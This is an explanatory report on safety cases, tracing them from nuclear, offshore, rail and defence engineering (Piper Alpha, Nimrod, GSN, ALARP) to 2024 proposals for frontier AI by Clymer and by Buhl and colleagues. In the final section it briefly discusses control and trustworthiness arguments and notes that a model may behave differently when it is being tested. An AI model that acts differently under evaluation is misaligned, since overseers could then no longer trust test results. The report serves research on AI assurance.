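# How AI safety researchers use safety cases and other assurance methods

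## What a safety case is and what counts as adopting one

A safety case is a written argument, with supporting evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. Engineers have written them for decades for nuclear plants, offshore platforms, railways and military equipment. Since about 2024, researchers who worry about catastrophe from advanced AI have proposed that AI companies write them for their most capable models. It is harder to say how far anyone has gone beyond proposing this, and the answer depends a good deal on what counts as adoption.

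### Claim, argument, evidence

The usual definition comes from the UK Ministry of Defence's Defence Standard 00-56, which describes a safety case as "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence", that makes a convincing and understandable case that a system is safe for a stated use in a stated setting. The ministry's guidance to its equipment projects, ASEMS's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), distinguishes the safety case from the safety case report, which summarises the arguments and evidence and records progress.

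The claim is the statement that someone needs to be convinced of. The evidence is the test results, analyses and records. The argument is the reasoning that leads from the evidence to the claim, and people tend to leave it out. When Kelly reviewed safety cases for industry, he often found hundreds of pages of failure analysis and very little explanation of how it related to the safety objectives, so the reader had to guess. He wrote in *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Management* (2003) that "Evidence without argument is unexplained", and added that an organisation can have a document called the Safety Case without having an actual safety case.

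Suppose a garage owner wants to claim that the air tank feeding her tyre inflators is safe to run in this workshop at up to 10 bar for the next ten years. (The figures are invented.) Her evidence is a certificate showing that a tester filled the tank with water, raised the pressure to 15 bar, held it there and saw no leak. Inspectioneering's *System Integrity Verification Through Pressure Testing* (2024) notes that a pass shows only that the part was not leaking during the test. The certificate alone therefore doesn't establish that the tank will be safe for ten years.

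Over ten years, a tank can develop damage that a test on the first day would not reveal. Each filling strains the metal and repeated filling fatigues it, a problem that designers sometimes overlook, according to *Up down up down*, an article from the British engineering research organisation TWI. The US workplace safety regulator, OSHA, describes cracking in deaerators, steel vessels that strip gas from boiler water. Corrosion and fatigue together appear to have caused most of it, generally around welds that had not been heat-treated. The certificate also does not cover what happens if the compressor's cut-off switch sticks and the pressure climbs past 15 bar.

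To get from the certificate to her claim, the owner needs several more statements, each with its own support:

- The tank held well over its working pressure when new (the certificate).
- A relief valve keeps the pressure under the limit (the valve's test record).
- The tank will go through fewer fillings in ten years than the steel can stand (a fatigue calculation and the compressor's log).
- An inspector will find corrosion before the wall gets too thin (an inspection schedule and thickness readings).
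- There is no other likely way for the tank to fail and hurt someone (a systematic search for ways it could).

Those statements, and the reasons for thinking that they add up to the claim, are the argument. A sceptic can now challenge a specific statement, for example by asking whether the compressor fills the tank twenty times an hour rather than four. He would not have known to ask this from the certificate alone. British law already requires something similar from owners of pressure systems, though it does not call the result a safety case. *Written schemes of examination* (2012), published by Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), explains that owners must show that they know the safe operating limits and that the system is safe within them.

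*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024), an early and much-cited proposal to bring the method into AI, divides a safety case into four parts: objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. (Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.) Scope is the set of conditions under which the argument holds. In the tank example, the scope is part of the claim (10 bar, this workshop, ten years). For an AI model, it should be stated separately because users and developers keep finding ways to get more out of a model after testing ends.

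In Buhl and colleagues' illustration, the objective is to keep the probability that the model causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths below one in ten million per year. The argument is that the model lacks the capability to cause such harm, and the evidence includes capability tests and a report from outside experts who tried to make it behave dangerously. The scope allows for a year of expected improvement in prompting and supporting software, and for some further training. Once the model improves beyond that allowance, the developer must write a new case, because a model that failed a weapons-knowledge test in March might pass it later. Buhl and colleagues do not claim that their sketch would suffice for any real system, and it is hard to see how capability tests could support a figure as small as one in ten million.

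Engineers usually draw sizeable arguments as diagrams, in one of two notations. One is Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE), from the safety consultancy Adelard. Adelard's *Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE)* defines a claim as a statement that can be true or false, an argument node as a description of the approach to supporting the claim, and an evidence node as a reference to the relevant report. Adelard makes the argument node optional where the audience will find the step obvious. This reduces clutter, but it can also leave a step unexplained when it needs explaining.

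Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) began at the University of York in the early 1990s. The Safety-Critical Systems Club's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) puts claims in rectangles as "goals", the reasoning that links them in parallelograms as "strategies", and references to evidence in circles as "solutions". Arrows may not form a loop, so no goal can support itself. A hollow diamond marks a goal left undeveloped. For the air tank, the strategy would be to argue over each way the tank can fail, and an oval marked "A" would record the assumption that the list of failures is complete, so that readers can see and challenge it. The club warns that drawing an argument in GSN does not establish that it is true.

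Some engineers also write the doubts into the diagram. Assurance 2.0, which Rushby (2024) summarises, extends CAE with "defeaters", which are reasons to doubt a claim. The author must answer each defeater or accept it as remaining doubt. The sticking cut-off switch is a defeater for anyone who relies on the certificate alone.

### Hazard, risk and how much is enough

A hazard is something that can cause harm, and a risk combines the likelihood of that harm with its severity. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* gives water on a staircase as an example of a hazard. The compressed air in the tank is also a hazard. Residual risk is the risk that remains after the relief valve, the inspections and every other measure are in place, and somebody has to decide whether to accept it.

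In Britain the test for that decision is usually ALARP, "as low as reasonably practicable". It is based on a 1949 Court of Appeal judgment, under which the owner weighs the risk against the money, time and trouble of reducing it. The test deliberately favours safety, so the owner must adopt a measure even if it costs more than it is worth, unless the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. In HSE's two extreme examples, spending £1 million would be grossly disproportionate to spare five employees bruised knees, but clearly not to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people. The larger the risk, the more disproportionate the cost must be before the owner can reject a measure.

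It is unclear how to apply this to AI. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) observe that if a model had even a negligible chance of ending humanity, the severity of the risk would appear infinite. They suggest that ALARP eases this difficulty. Under HSE's own rule, it may make the difficulty worse, because no finite cost is disproportionate to an unlimited harm. The cost of not building the model is finite, so the rule could require developers not to build it.

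ALARP belongs to goal-based regulation, in which the regulator sets a safety outcome and leaves the operator to show how it has met it. The alternative is to prescribe specific measures, such as a wall thickness or a type of valve. HSE likes the flexibility of goal-based regulation but admits that it requires both operators and inspectors to exercise judgement. A safety case suits such a regime because it gives the operator a way to set out that judgement for others to check.

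Engineers also expect a safety case to be through-life, meaning that it covers the system from design through operation to retirement. The Ministry of Defence wants work on it to start at the concept stage and asks for reports at at least five points, from the full business case to entry into service. Kelly retells a story from the Sellafield nuclear site that shows why an early start matters. The designers of a new plant worked more or less independently of the people writing its safety case. They took a firm proposal to the safety department, which found hazards so serious that nobody could write a convincing case. The same thing happened with the redesign. The designers produced an acceptable plant only on the third redesign, when they took the safety case into account from the start.

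If nobody is willing to send a design back for changes, the safety case can become what engineers call "paper safety", meaning documents that confirm a decision already made without making the system safer.

### Two groups, and two kinds of document

In this report, AI safety researchers are those whose main concern is catastrophic or existential risk from advanced AI. They work at companies such as Anthropic and Google DeepMind, at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), in universities, and at non-profits such as the Centre for the Governance of AI, where Buhl and colleagues wrote their paper.

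Assurance engineers are practitioners and academics trained in safety assurance, the discipline of establishing justified confidence that a system's risks have been reduced enough. Most of them work on physical systems or the software inside them, at organisations such as BAE Systems, Thales, Leonardo, LR Rail, Adelard, the Ministry of Defence and the University of York, all of which contributed to the GSN standard. They overlap a little with AI safety researchers. Ibrahim Habli of York, for example, helped with the GSN standard and co-wrote *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, which is about AI.

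A safety case is easy to confuse with a frontier safety framework, which AI companies already publish. A framework is a company's policy on which model capabilities call for which safeguards, and it applies to every frontier model the company makes. A safety case is an argument about the safety of one system. Showing that the developer followed its framework is only part of that argument. As Buhl and colleagues point out, a developer that relies on its framework must also justify the framework, by explaining why a model that stays below the capability thresholds is safe enough to release.

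### Five degrees of adoption

People who say that AI safety researchers "use" safety cases may mean any of five things.

| Degree | What has happened | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Recommending | Someone argues that developers should write safety cases | Papers, policy proposals, stated opinions |
| Sketching | Someone outlines how a case might run, with no real decision at stake | Published sketches and templates |
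| Writing | A developer completes a case for a real system | The case, or a detailed account of it |
| Independent review | People outside the team responsible examine the case and are free to reject it | The review, with the reviewers' names and access |
| Deciding | The release, or another step, would not go ahead if the case failed | A binding rule, or a decision that changed |

The last three degrees follow the process that Buhl and colleagues describe, in which a developer produces the case, an internal or external reviewer examines it, and decision-makers such as a board or a regulator act on it. A company can reach the five degrees out of order, for example by promising, before it has written a safety case, that its decisions will depend on them.

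Deciding whether a sketch counts as adoption takes some care, because engineers write outlines too. Kelly describes a preliminary safety case, which a project team prepares before it has a detailed design. It sets out the hazards, the intended line of argument and the evidence the team expects to gather, much as an AI safety sketch does. But the team has a real system to build and a customer or regulator to satisfy, and must later replace the outline with a full case. Most people who write a sketch for a hypothetical model have no such obligation.

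A company may use its own staff as independent examiners of its pressure equipment, but HSE's *Pressure Systems Safety Regulations 2000 (PSSR)* says that the examiner should be independent of the people who operate the equipment and have the authority to stop its use. The safety department's findings at Sellafield also had enough influence to make the designers start again. Without an effect like this, it is difficult to tell whether a decision was based on a safety case or just had one attached.

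No single kind of evidence covers all five degrees. Researchers' papers can show that they recommend or sketch safety cases, but more sketches would not show that anyone has reached the third degree, writing one. Assurance engineers' reviews of those papers help show how good the sketches are. The main public evidence for writing, review and decision is what companies publish about real models. This evidence is skewed because companies choose what to release, and an internal safety case may leave no public trace. Company documents also have to be judged by their content rather than their titles. A risk report, in which a developer states the risks it sees and its evidence about them, is not a safety case if it stops short of concluding that the system is safe.

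Regulatory and accident records from older industries show what the last three degrees of adoption look like where the law requires them. These records also provide evidence on whether those degrees prevent harm, but they cannot establish that any AI company has reached them. Researchers' stated opinions show who recommends safety cases and why others object, but they are weak evidence of practice, because a researcher who thinks little of the method may work for a company that uses it. Once other evidence has established how far adoption goes, studies of the research community and its institutions can help explain why it stops there.

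## Safety cases in regulated industries: who writes them and whether they work

In most industries that use safety cases, the company that makes or runs the hazardous equipment writes the case, and a regulator or customer decides whether to accept it. Britain has used safety cases the longest. Feakins and colleagues date the formal start to 1965, in the nuclear industry. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) attributes the method's development to several disasters, notably the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, the explosion at the Flixborough chemical works in 1974 and the fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform in 1988.

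On 6 July 1988, the crew of the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea started a pump without knowing that an earlier shift had removed the pump's safety valve for maintenance. Gas liquids leaked and exploded, and 167 people died. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, recommended in 1990 that every operator be required to submit a safety case. Under the 1992 regulations, an operator could run an installation only if HSE had accepted its safety case. This is the fifth degree of adoption, where a decision depends on the case.

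The thinking behind the regulations was older than the accident. Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, trace the British safety case process to a government committee that examined in the 1970s why prescriptive safety rules were not keeping workplaces safe. The committee concluded that the rules encouraged people to comply without thinking, and took so long to make that many were out of date almost as soon as they took effect.

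| Where | What prompted it | What calls for it | Who writes it | Who reviews it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK nuclear sites | Windscale fire, 1957 | Site licences under the Nuclear Installations Act 1965 | Licence holder | Nuclear regulator |
| UK offshore oil and gas | Piper Alpha, 1988 | Regulations of 1992 | Operator | HSE |
| UK railways | Privatisation in the 1990s | Regulations from 1994 to 2006; the EN 50129 standard for signalling | Operators; signalling suppliers | HSE and, at first, the track owner; independent assessors for signalling |
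| UK defence | No single accident | Ministry policy and contracts, through Defence Standard 00-56 | Contractors and ministry project teams | The ministry, with independent advice |
| High-rise housing in England | Grenfell Tower fire, 2017 | Building Safety Act 2022 | The person accountable for the building | Building Safety Regulator |
| Cars, internationally | More electronics and software in vehicles | ISO 26262 (2011), a voluntary standard | Manufacturers and suppliers | An assessor outside the development team, sometimes from the same company |
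| Autonomous vehicles, mainly in the US | Road testing of driverless cars | UL 4600 (2020), a voluntary standard | Developer | An independent assessor |
| Infusion pumps in the US | Pump failures and recalls | Guidance of 2014 from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), not binding | Manufacturer | FDA |

The obligations toward the bottom of the table are much weaker. A British nuclear operator needs its regulator's permission, whereas a carmaker mostly follows ISO 26262 because its customers expect it to. The FDA recommends a safety case for infusion pumps, which deliver drugs at a controlled rate, but a manufacturer may try to satisfy the agency in another way.

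In 2006 Britain stopped requiring safety cases from railway operators and began requiring safety certificates instead. An operator earns a certificate by showing that it has a suitable safety management system. Railway engineers still write safety cases for signalling because the standard EN 50129 requires them, as Hobbs (2015) notes in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*.

The use of safety cases varies outside Britain. Kelly described a marked shift in Europe from prescriptive codes towards safety cases. Graydon and Holloway say that Australia uses them for oil and gas and that Norway has a similar process. International standards recommend them for railway electronics and for managing radioactive waste, according to *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018).

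The United States has adopted safety cases in only some areas, and much of its aviation regulation is prescriptive. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft, engines and propellers, and considers software only as part of a particular aircraft (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024, *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*). Developers of that software usually follow DO-178C, a standard that sets out the activities they must carry out and the records they must keep.

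In *Safety Cases for Certification*, Rushby objects that standards usually specify the evidence but leave the claims and arguments implicit. For example, developers of critical aircraft software must show how thoroughly their tests exercise the conditions in the code. Rushby asks whether a good result is evidence of good testing or of good requirements, which an assessor cannot easily tell without a stated argument. American nuclear regulation is also largely prescriptive, although plant operators submit long safety analysis reports that serve some of the same purposes as a safety case.

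### Machines with learned components

Engineers were working on safety cases for AI before anyone proposed them for frontier models. In *Safety Cases*, a critical review of research on the method, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins cite a 2015 procedure for building assurance arguments for drones and a 2019 argument pattern (a reusable outline) for machine learning in medical diagnosis. They found very little reported reuse of patterns, mainly because few people publish their experience.

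In 2021 researchers at the University of York published AMLAS, a step-by-step method for arguing that a machine-learning component is safe enough for its role in a larger system. It covers the component's safety requirements, training data, training, testing and deployment. The developer of a pedestrian detector might begin with how early the car must detect someone in order to stop, and turn that into a requirement for the detector's range and accuracy. The developer then has to show in the safety case that the training data include the kinds of people, weather and lighting the car will encounter.

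UL 4600 covers the whole autonomous vehicle and gives developers long lists of topics that their safety case should address. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, published its approach to safety cases in 2023. The approach covers hazards from the vehicle's design, the way it drives and the running of the service. The publication describes the method but does not include the full case, so outsiders cannot check the argument for any particular release.

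Drones, taxis and diagnostic tools each have a fairly definite purpose and setting, so their engineers can list the hazards. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that the developer of a general-purpose model typically does not know where people will use it. The earlier work shows that safety cases can be written for systems with learned components, but it is less helpful for identifying hazards when the use is open-ended.

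### The Nimrod safety case

AI safety researchers who recommend safety cases often cite their use in older industries, so it matters whether they worked there. The most detailed public evidence is about a safety case that failed.

On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air. Fuel had leaked onto a hot pipe in a part of the fuselage that the crew could not reach and that had no automatic fire suppression. All 14 people on board died. Eighteen months earlier, the Ministry of Defence and its contractors had concluded in a safety case that the aircraft was safe.

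Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, investigated the loss of RAF Nimrod XV230 and published *The Nimrod Review* in 2009. The safety case had taken nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to a passage quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. BAE Systems carried out the first two phases and a Ministry of Defence project team the third. The defence technology company QinetiQ acted as independent adviser, according to the review's summary, reposted as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*. On paper, the Nimrod met the last three degrees of adoption: a completed case for a real system, some independent scrutiny and a formal sign-off.

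In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), a speech to nuclear engineers, Haddon-Cave said that the Nimrod safety case had failed to close off or properly mitigate 40 per cent of the risks, including the fatal one. It did not address the lack of fire suppression in a compartment where fuel could reach pipes at 400 degrees. The crews and engineers at the aircraft's home base did not help write the case, and very few of them knew it existed. Officials signed it off during a PowerPoint session.

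Haddon-Cave thought the underlying reason was that nearly everyone involved assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. That record included fuel leaks in the 1970s and 1980s, which people had come to regard as normal. The aircraft had also been changed, and *The folly of 'paper safety'*, by the safety consultancy Risktec, lists design flaws introduced in 1969, 1979 and 1989. By the 2000s the air force was flying the ageing fleet harder, and the ministry kept postponing its retirement.

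The ministry had also asked for a reconstruction of the safety case that the old aircraft's designers should have written at the time, which is difficult. John McDermid and Tim Kelly of York argued, and Haddon-Cave agreed, that doing this for old systems is counterproductive. They would rather engineers looked at the current hazards and reported where the controls fall short. A safety case that starts from the original drawings can easily miss the effects of decades of wear on the aircraft.

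Haddon-Cave concluded that a competent safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss. This is plausible, since anyone who looked could have found the fuel and the hot pipes. But the conclusion is counterfactual, and it comes close to making the method unfalsifiable. If a good safety case is one that finds the important hazards, every accident can be blamed on a bad safety case rather than on the method.

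He also criticized military safety cases in general. He said they were too long, sometimes because consultants wanted to justify their invoices, and that they gave trivial hazards the same attention as catastrophic ones. Auditors checked how the document was produced, not whether its content was right. He was wary of GSN too, having seen diagrams several yards long. He thought complexity gave people false comfort, and that a diagram that begins by claiming the system is safe can become a self-fulfilling prophecy.

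Lord Cullen had heard similar criticisms of railway safety cases at his inquiry into the 1999 Ladbroke Grove train collision, which killed 31 people in London. Cullen was the judge who had recommended safety cases for the offshore industry about a decade earlier. Witnesses at the inquiry said that rail operators relied on outside consultants for their safety cases and wrote them mainly to comply with the regulations. A former railway inspector complained that auditors followed paper trails and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate. Finding the same faults in two industries makes it harder to dismiss the Nimrod case as one badly managed contract.

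Inquiries like these can show in detail how a safety case fails, but not how often safety cases fail, because they cover only those that came before a disaster. At Sellafield, for example, where the safety case forced the designers to start again, there was no accident for a judge to investigate.

Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases, which he called invaluable when used properly. He recommended that the armed forces write their own, keep them short and give the people who fly and maintain the aircraft a major role. He also wanted to rename them "risk cases", so that authors would not start by assuming safety. *Nimrod Review* (2009), a short public statement by Haddon-Cave, notes that the ministry accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations, including a new approach to safety cases. But Feakins and colleagues report that the ministry reviewed risk cases and rejected them, and its 2024 guidance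 still uses the term "safety case".

### Confirmation bias and false assurance

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), thinks the problem lies in both the method and how people carry it out. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, Leveson (2011) uses "safety case" only for an argument that a system is safe. Her main objection is confirmation bias. Engineers who have to argue that a system is safe will tend to look for evidence that it is and overlook evidence that it isn't.

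Hawkins describes two related problems that she raises. Engineers often write the safety case after they have finished the design, when the pressure to declare the system safe is greatest, and they may produce safety only on paper. In a mailing-list discussion, the safety researcher Andrew Rae summarised her as saying that a safety case also leads the regulator to adopt the developer's outlook instead of looking for faults.

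The Nimrod fits this description well, and critics of safety cases have cited it. MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk Management in the Oil and Gas Industry* warns of a "paperwork culture" in dangerous industries and says the accident report named the use of safety cases as a major contributor to the loss of the aircraft. Haddon-Cave, who wrote the accident report, thought safety cases had become dangerous in some fields, but he blamed the way the ministry and its contractors produced them and recommended keeping the method.

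One reply to Leveson is that other regimes have the same weakness. In *The Next Accident Awaits*, a post in that mailing-list discussion, Ladkin (2014) asked why, if confirmation bias is such a problem, the engineers who check civil aircraft designs do not suffer badly from it. This is a fair question to put to someone who prefers prescriptive rules, but it does not show that safety cases are free of the bias, and the aircraft engineers may in fact suffer from it.

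In another thread, *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias* (2014), a contributor restated Leveson's charge more precisely, as the claim that people are more likely to conclude wrongly that a system is safe under a safety case regime than under one where they tick off specific protective measures. The contributor accepted that this might be true of the American oil industry but doubted that confirmation bias was the right name for it. Another post in the thread mentioned companies that submit the same case for the same equipment to both kinds of regulator, with no sign of systematic bias. This is one engineer's impression, but somebody could make the comparison properly. If the documents really are the same, any difference would have to come from how the regulators read them.

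Habli and colleagues partly agree with Leveson. They reject the idea that engineers only produce safety cases at the end of development, but they consider the risk of confirmation bias credible. Hobbs goes further and says researchers have shown that producing a safety case free of this bias is extremely difficult, or even impossible.

Hawkins also accepts that the problem is real and tries to fix it by changing the order of work. In his method, an engineer proposes one level of the argument, then has to look for reasons to doubt it before starting on the next. In his example, the top claim is that an insulin pump is adequately safe for routine use, and the first level below it covers the three hazards in the hazard log: low blood sugar, high blood sugar, and infection.

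A challenge to such an argument can take two forms. A "rebuttal" is evidence that a claim is false, such as a record of the pump giving an overdose that the designers had called impossible. An "undercutting" challenge weakens the support for a claim without showing that the claim is false. If the engineers had tested the pump only with water, the results might be weak evidence of how it handles insulin. (Both examples are invented.) Hawkins also separates the argument about hazards from the argument about whether to trust the evidence, because mixing the two tends to make the hazards hard to find among pages about staff training and software tools. Independent reviewers then examine the case, possibly several times, and the engineers revise it when the system or its use changes.

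These steps seem sensible, and the people who wrote the Nimrod safety case could have used them. But Hawkins works through the pump example without testing whether the steps reduce bias. He had earlier written with Habli and Alexander that such an example can explain a method but has no external validity.

Bias is one way safety work can mislead the people who rely on it. *Probative Blindness and False Assurance about Safety* (Rae and Alexander, 2017) uses the term "probative blindness" for a broader problem, in which a safety activity gives people more confidence than its findings about real problems justify. The term applies only to an activity that was carried out at a particular time, was expected to reveal something about safety, and did not change the organisation's beliefs.

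This is different from neglecting safety. Before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, NASA willingly put much effort into safety analysis but was very reluctant to believe it had a serious problem. The Nimrod safety case also appears to fit the definition, because the ministry believed the aircraft was safe before it paid for four years of work and still believed so afterwards.

Rae and Alexander studied four major accidents. They listed the safety activities in each official report and its supporting documents, then checked whether each activity fit their definition or another explanation, such as that nobody had done the necessary work. They had to assume that people acted reasonably given what they believed, because nobody can tell an honest mistake from negligence in hindsight.

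They also chose accidents in which beliefs about safety had played a significant part. Their study can therefore show that false assurance happens and what it looks like, but not how common it is or whether safety cases produce more of it than checklists do. The definition also seems hard to use before an accident, because an honest review of a system that really is safe would leave everyone's beliefs unchanged too.

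### Scores for confidence

A regulator who reads a safety case has to decide whether its argument is strong enough. Some researchers have proposed calculating this by having an analyst score each piece of evidence and using a formula to combine the scores into a figure for confidence in the top claim. Graydon and Holloway, at NASA's Langley Research Center, examined twelve such techniques. Five used Bayesian networks, which combine probabilities through a web of dependencies, six used theories that score belief and uncertainty separately, and one used a weighted average.

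Graydon and Holloway reproduced the published examples and then altered them to see whether each technique would give an implausible answer. Nine of the twelve did. They could not test the other three this way, because two had no worked example they could reproduce and the third's example did not lend itself to plausible variations.

One common fault was that the calculation hid missing or contrary evidence. Suppose a case takes a plain average over 21 hazards, and the engineers have dealt fully with 20 but have no evidence about the last. The average is 20/21, or about 95 per cent, which looks reassuring even if the last hazard is the one that will kill people. Another fault was that the result depended on how the engineers divided up the hazards. Splitting one well-controlled hazard into five entries raises the average to 24/25, or 96 per cent, without making the system any safer.

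A counterexample shows only that a technique can go wrong. The technique could still do better on average than unaided judgement, but its supporters would need experiments or historical studies to show this, and Graydon and Holloway found few of either.

The nearest thing to an experiment was a study by Cyra and Górski, in which 31 master's students rated the strength of short argument steps on a five-point scale and later rated some of the same steps again. A student's two ratings typically differed by 0.62 to 1.03 points, depending on the kind of step. The formula's results differed from the students' ratings by about as much, 0.66 to 1.10 points.

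Cyra and Górski wanted to calibrate and validate their formula, but Graydon and Holloway object that they appear to have used the same data for both. The students' inconsistency may matter more to anyone who relies on reviewers. A reader whose rating shifts by up to a whole category on a second reading gives a regulator an unreliable basis for a decision. Experienced assessors might be more consistent, and a full safety case gives them more information than a single step. Even so, this is one of the few measurements of how people judge assurance arguments, though it does not test whether their judgements lead to safer systems.

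The researchers presented another of the techniques to 21 safety experts and asked whether it would lead to more accurate assessments of evidence. Thirteen agreed, four of them strongly, and the other eight were neutral. Graydon and Holloway note that people sometimes give the answer they think the researchers want. The experts also had no data on how well it worked, so the survey measures how promising the technique sounded.

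Bloomfield and Rushby (2022) defend a narrower use of numbers. They calculate a score only after reviewers have judged a case logically sound, and mainly for less critical systems or to weigh remaining doubts. This should prevent the worst kind of masking, because an unsupported claim about a hazard would make the case unsound before anyone calculated a score. It doesn't establish that the score is accurate.

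### Comparing safety cases with the alternatives

People who write safety cases often like them. Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill reviewed the literature and interviewed practitioners for NASA in 2017, and collected seven claims in favour of assurance cases, the broader category that includes safety cases. The claims included that assurance cases are more comprehensive than conventional methods alone, organise information better and make responsibilities clearer. Another claim, that they succeed "where suitable", would be hard to disprove. Habli and colleagues point out that all these claims rest on self-reporting and on a literature with very little systematic evidence.

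A year earlier Sujan and colleagues, including Habli, had reviewed practice in six British industries to see what healthcare could learn from them. They too noted the lack of empirical evaluation, in work funded by the Health Foundation, a British charity. Habli and colleagues themselves conclude that the evidence for the value of safety cases is weak. All three worked at York, which has done as much as anywhere to develop and promote the method, so they had little reason to understate the evidence.

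Safety cases should be weighed against other safety work that could use the same time and money. Some researchers think detailed, industry-specific standards would be a better use of both. Civil aviation is the obvious comparison. According to Bloomfield and Rushby's 2024 paper, no modern aircraft has crashed because engineers failed to verify that a system met its safety requirements. They attribute the failures that have occurred to an earlier stage, when engineers identify hazards and write the requirements.

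Bloomfield and Rushby's main example is the Boeing 737 MAX, which crashed twice after software called MCAS pushed the nose down in response to a faulty sensor. The engineers had not dealt with the likelihood and danger of a single sensor failing. Bloomfield and Rushby favour assurance cases, but their account is favourable to the prescriptive approach for the work that its standards specify.

The Nimrod and the 737 MAX came from different regulatory regimes, but in both cases the engineers did not deal properly with a hazard they could have found. A safety case should help with this because its argument has to start with the hazards. But an engineer can write that the team has controlled "all identified hazards" when it has missed the one that matters, and no notation for writing safety cases will identify the missing hazard.

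Accident figures would not easily show whether safety cases work either. Even if offshore deaths fell sharply after 1992, it would be hard to say how much of the fall was due to safety cases, because Cullen had made 106 recommendations after Piper Alpha and the industry also got a new safety regulator. The accidents that safety cases are mainly meant to prevent are also so rare that a company could go decades without one under almost any regime. None of the inquiries, reviews, surveys and experiments compares similar systems with and without a safety case for long enough to show a difference in harm.

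Habli and colleagues outline a study that would come closer by comparing aircraft software assured with a full safety case in GSN, with a detailed hazard log, or with the records that DO-178C requires. Researchers would first check whether the engineers better understood how software failures contribute to hazards, then count the safety events caused by the software over five years of operation.

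They expect the answer to depend on how new the system is. A more rigorous argument might make almost no difference to wheel-braking software in a piloted airliner, which engineers already understand well, but it might do more for software that steers an unmanned aircraft along a taxiway by itself. If they are right, the long experience with familiar systems could understate what safety cases can do for new ones, but nobody has tested this.

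Such a study would be expensive, and it is unclear whether industry would pay for it. Companies are reluctant to share their safety cases, and few managers would approve doing the same assurance work two or three times for research. Habli and colleagues therefore think detailed case studies of single projects are more feasible. These could show whether writing a safety case made the engineers change the design, but not whether a cheaper method would have led to the same change.

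## The published record: how much AI safety researchers have written, and who wrote it

Almost everything AI safety researchers have published about safety cases dates from 2024 or later. Most of it recommends the method or outlines what a case might look like, and a small group of people wrote much of it.

A few people had published related work before the 2024 proposal. Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer, helped write a set of safety case templates for autonomous systems in 2021 and published on AI assurance more generally in 2023. Also in 2023, Leonie Koessler and Jonas Schuett reviewed risk-assessment techniques from other dangerous industries, with companies trying to build artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most tasks) in mind. Both later wrote the 2024 proposal with Buhl and colleagues, so the interest in safety cases grew partly out of a wider interest in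 borrowing methods from older industries.

### The proposals of 2024

In March 2024 Joshua Clymer and three co-authors published *Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems*, the earliest AI safety paper on a list that Feakins and colleagues later compiled. They wanted developers to argue that a model is unlikely to cause a catastrophe during a limited "deployment window". They defined a catastrophe as thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage.

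Their most lasting contribution was probably to sort the arguments into four categories. A developer can argue that a model cannot cause serious harm (inability), that other measures would stop it from causing harm (control), that it reliably behaves well although it could cause harm (trustworthiness), or that other AI systems have verified that it is safe (deference). AISI researchers based several later sketches on these categories. Clymer and his co-authors also suggested that a regulator could read a "risk case", which argues that the system is dangerous, alongside the developer's safety case. Haddon-Cave had used the same term for a replacement for the safety case.

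Buhl and colleagues followed in October 2024 with a paper that dealt more with institutions. In one of the two settings they describe, a company's senior managers could use a safety case to decide whether to train or release a model. Writing the argument down should expose gaps in it and show which conclusions no longer hold if, say, a safeguard stops working. The company would have to pay for the record-keeping and for a fairly high standard of risk management, though the second cost is new only to companies that have not done what they already promised.

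The other setting is regulation. A government could require developers to submit safety cases purely for information, with no power to block a release, while its staff learned how to read them. Or it could use the cases to judge whether a developer had met a legal duty to manage risk. An alternative is to require every developer to run a particular test, such as one that measures whether its model helps people make biological weapons. Anyone can check whether a developer ran the test, but the test may be out of date within a year, and nobody has a reason to invent a better one. With a safety case, the developer would choose the test and explain why the result is good enough. This puts the work on the people who know most about the model, but it costs more, is harder for outsiders to check, and depends on the regulator's judgement.

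Buhl and colleagues think conditions in frontier AI favour safety cases because experts are unsure which precautions work, rules are slow to change, developers know more than regulators, and the few companies involved can afford the expense. They would still add specific rules in better-understood areas and, as the frontier advances, turn good practice into rules for less advanced models.

I suspect their first reason is weaker than it looks.

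If nobody knows which precautions work, a reviewer will also struggle to tell a good argument about them from a bad one. Buhl and colleagues accept much of this. The open problems they list include the lack of an agreed method and of an agreed standard for an adequate case.

Buhl and colleagues also expect the easiest arguments to stop working. Early safety cases can argue that a model lacks dangerous capabilities, because developers already test for them, but a model that has those capabilities will need a different argument. Nobody has well-established evidence for arguments based on control, trustworthiness or deference, and a model may behave differently when it is being tested. Convincing cases for such models may have to wait for breakthroughs in safety research. If so, Buhl and colleagues say, developers should not deploy the models.

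The remaining problems are about review. A company's own safety team knows the model well but is not very independent, while an outside ethics board is more independent but has less time and expertise. A regulator may have to pay unusually high salaries to attract competent reviewers, and needs a secure way to receive confidential documents. Buhl and colleagues would like third parties to supply evidence or review whole cases, but few organisations could do this yet. They cite Haddon-Cave and Leveson on the consequences of weak review.

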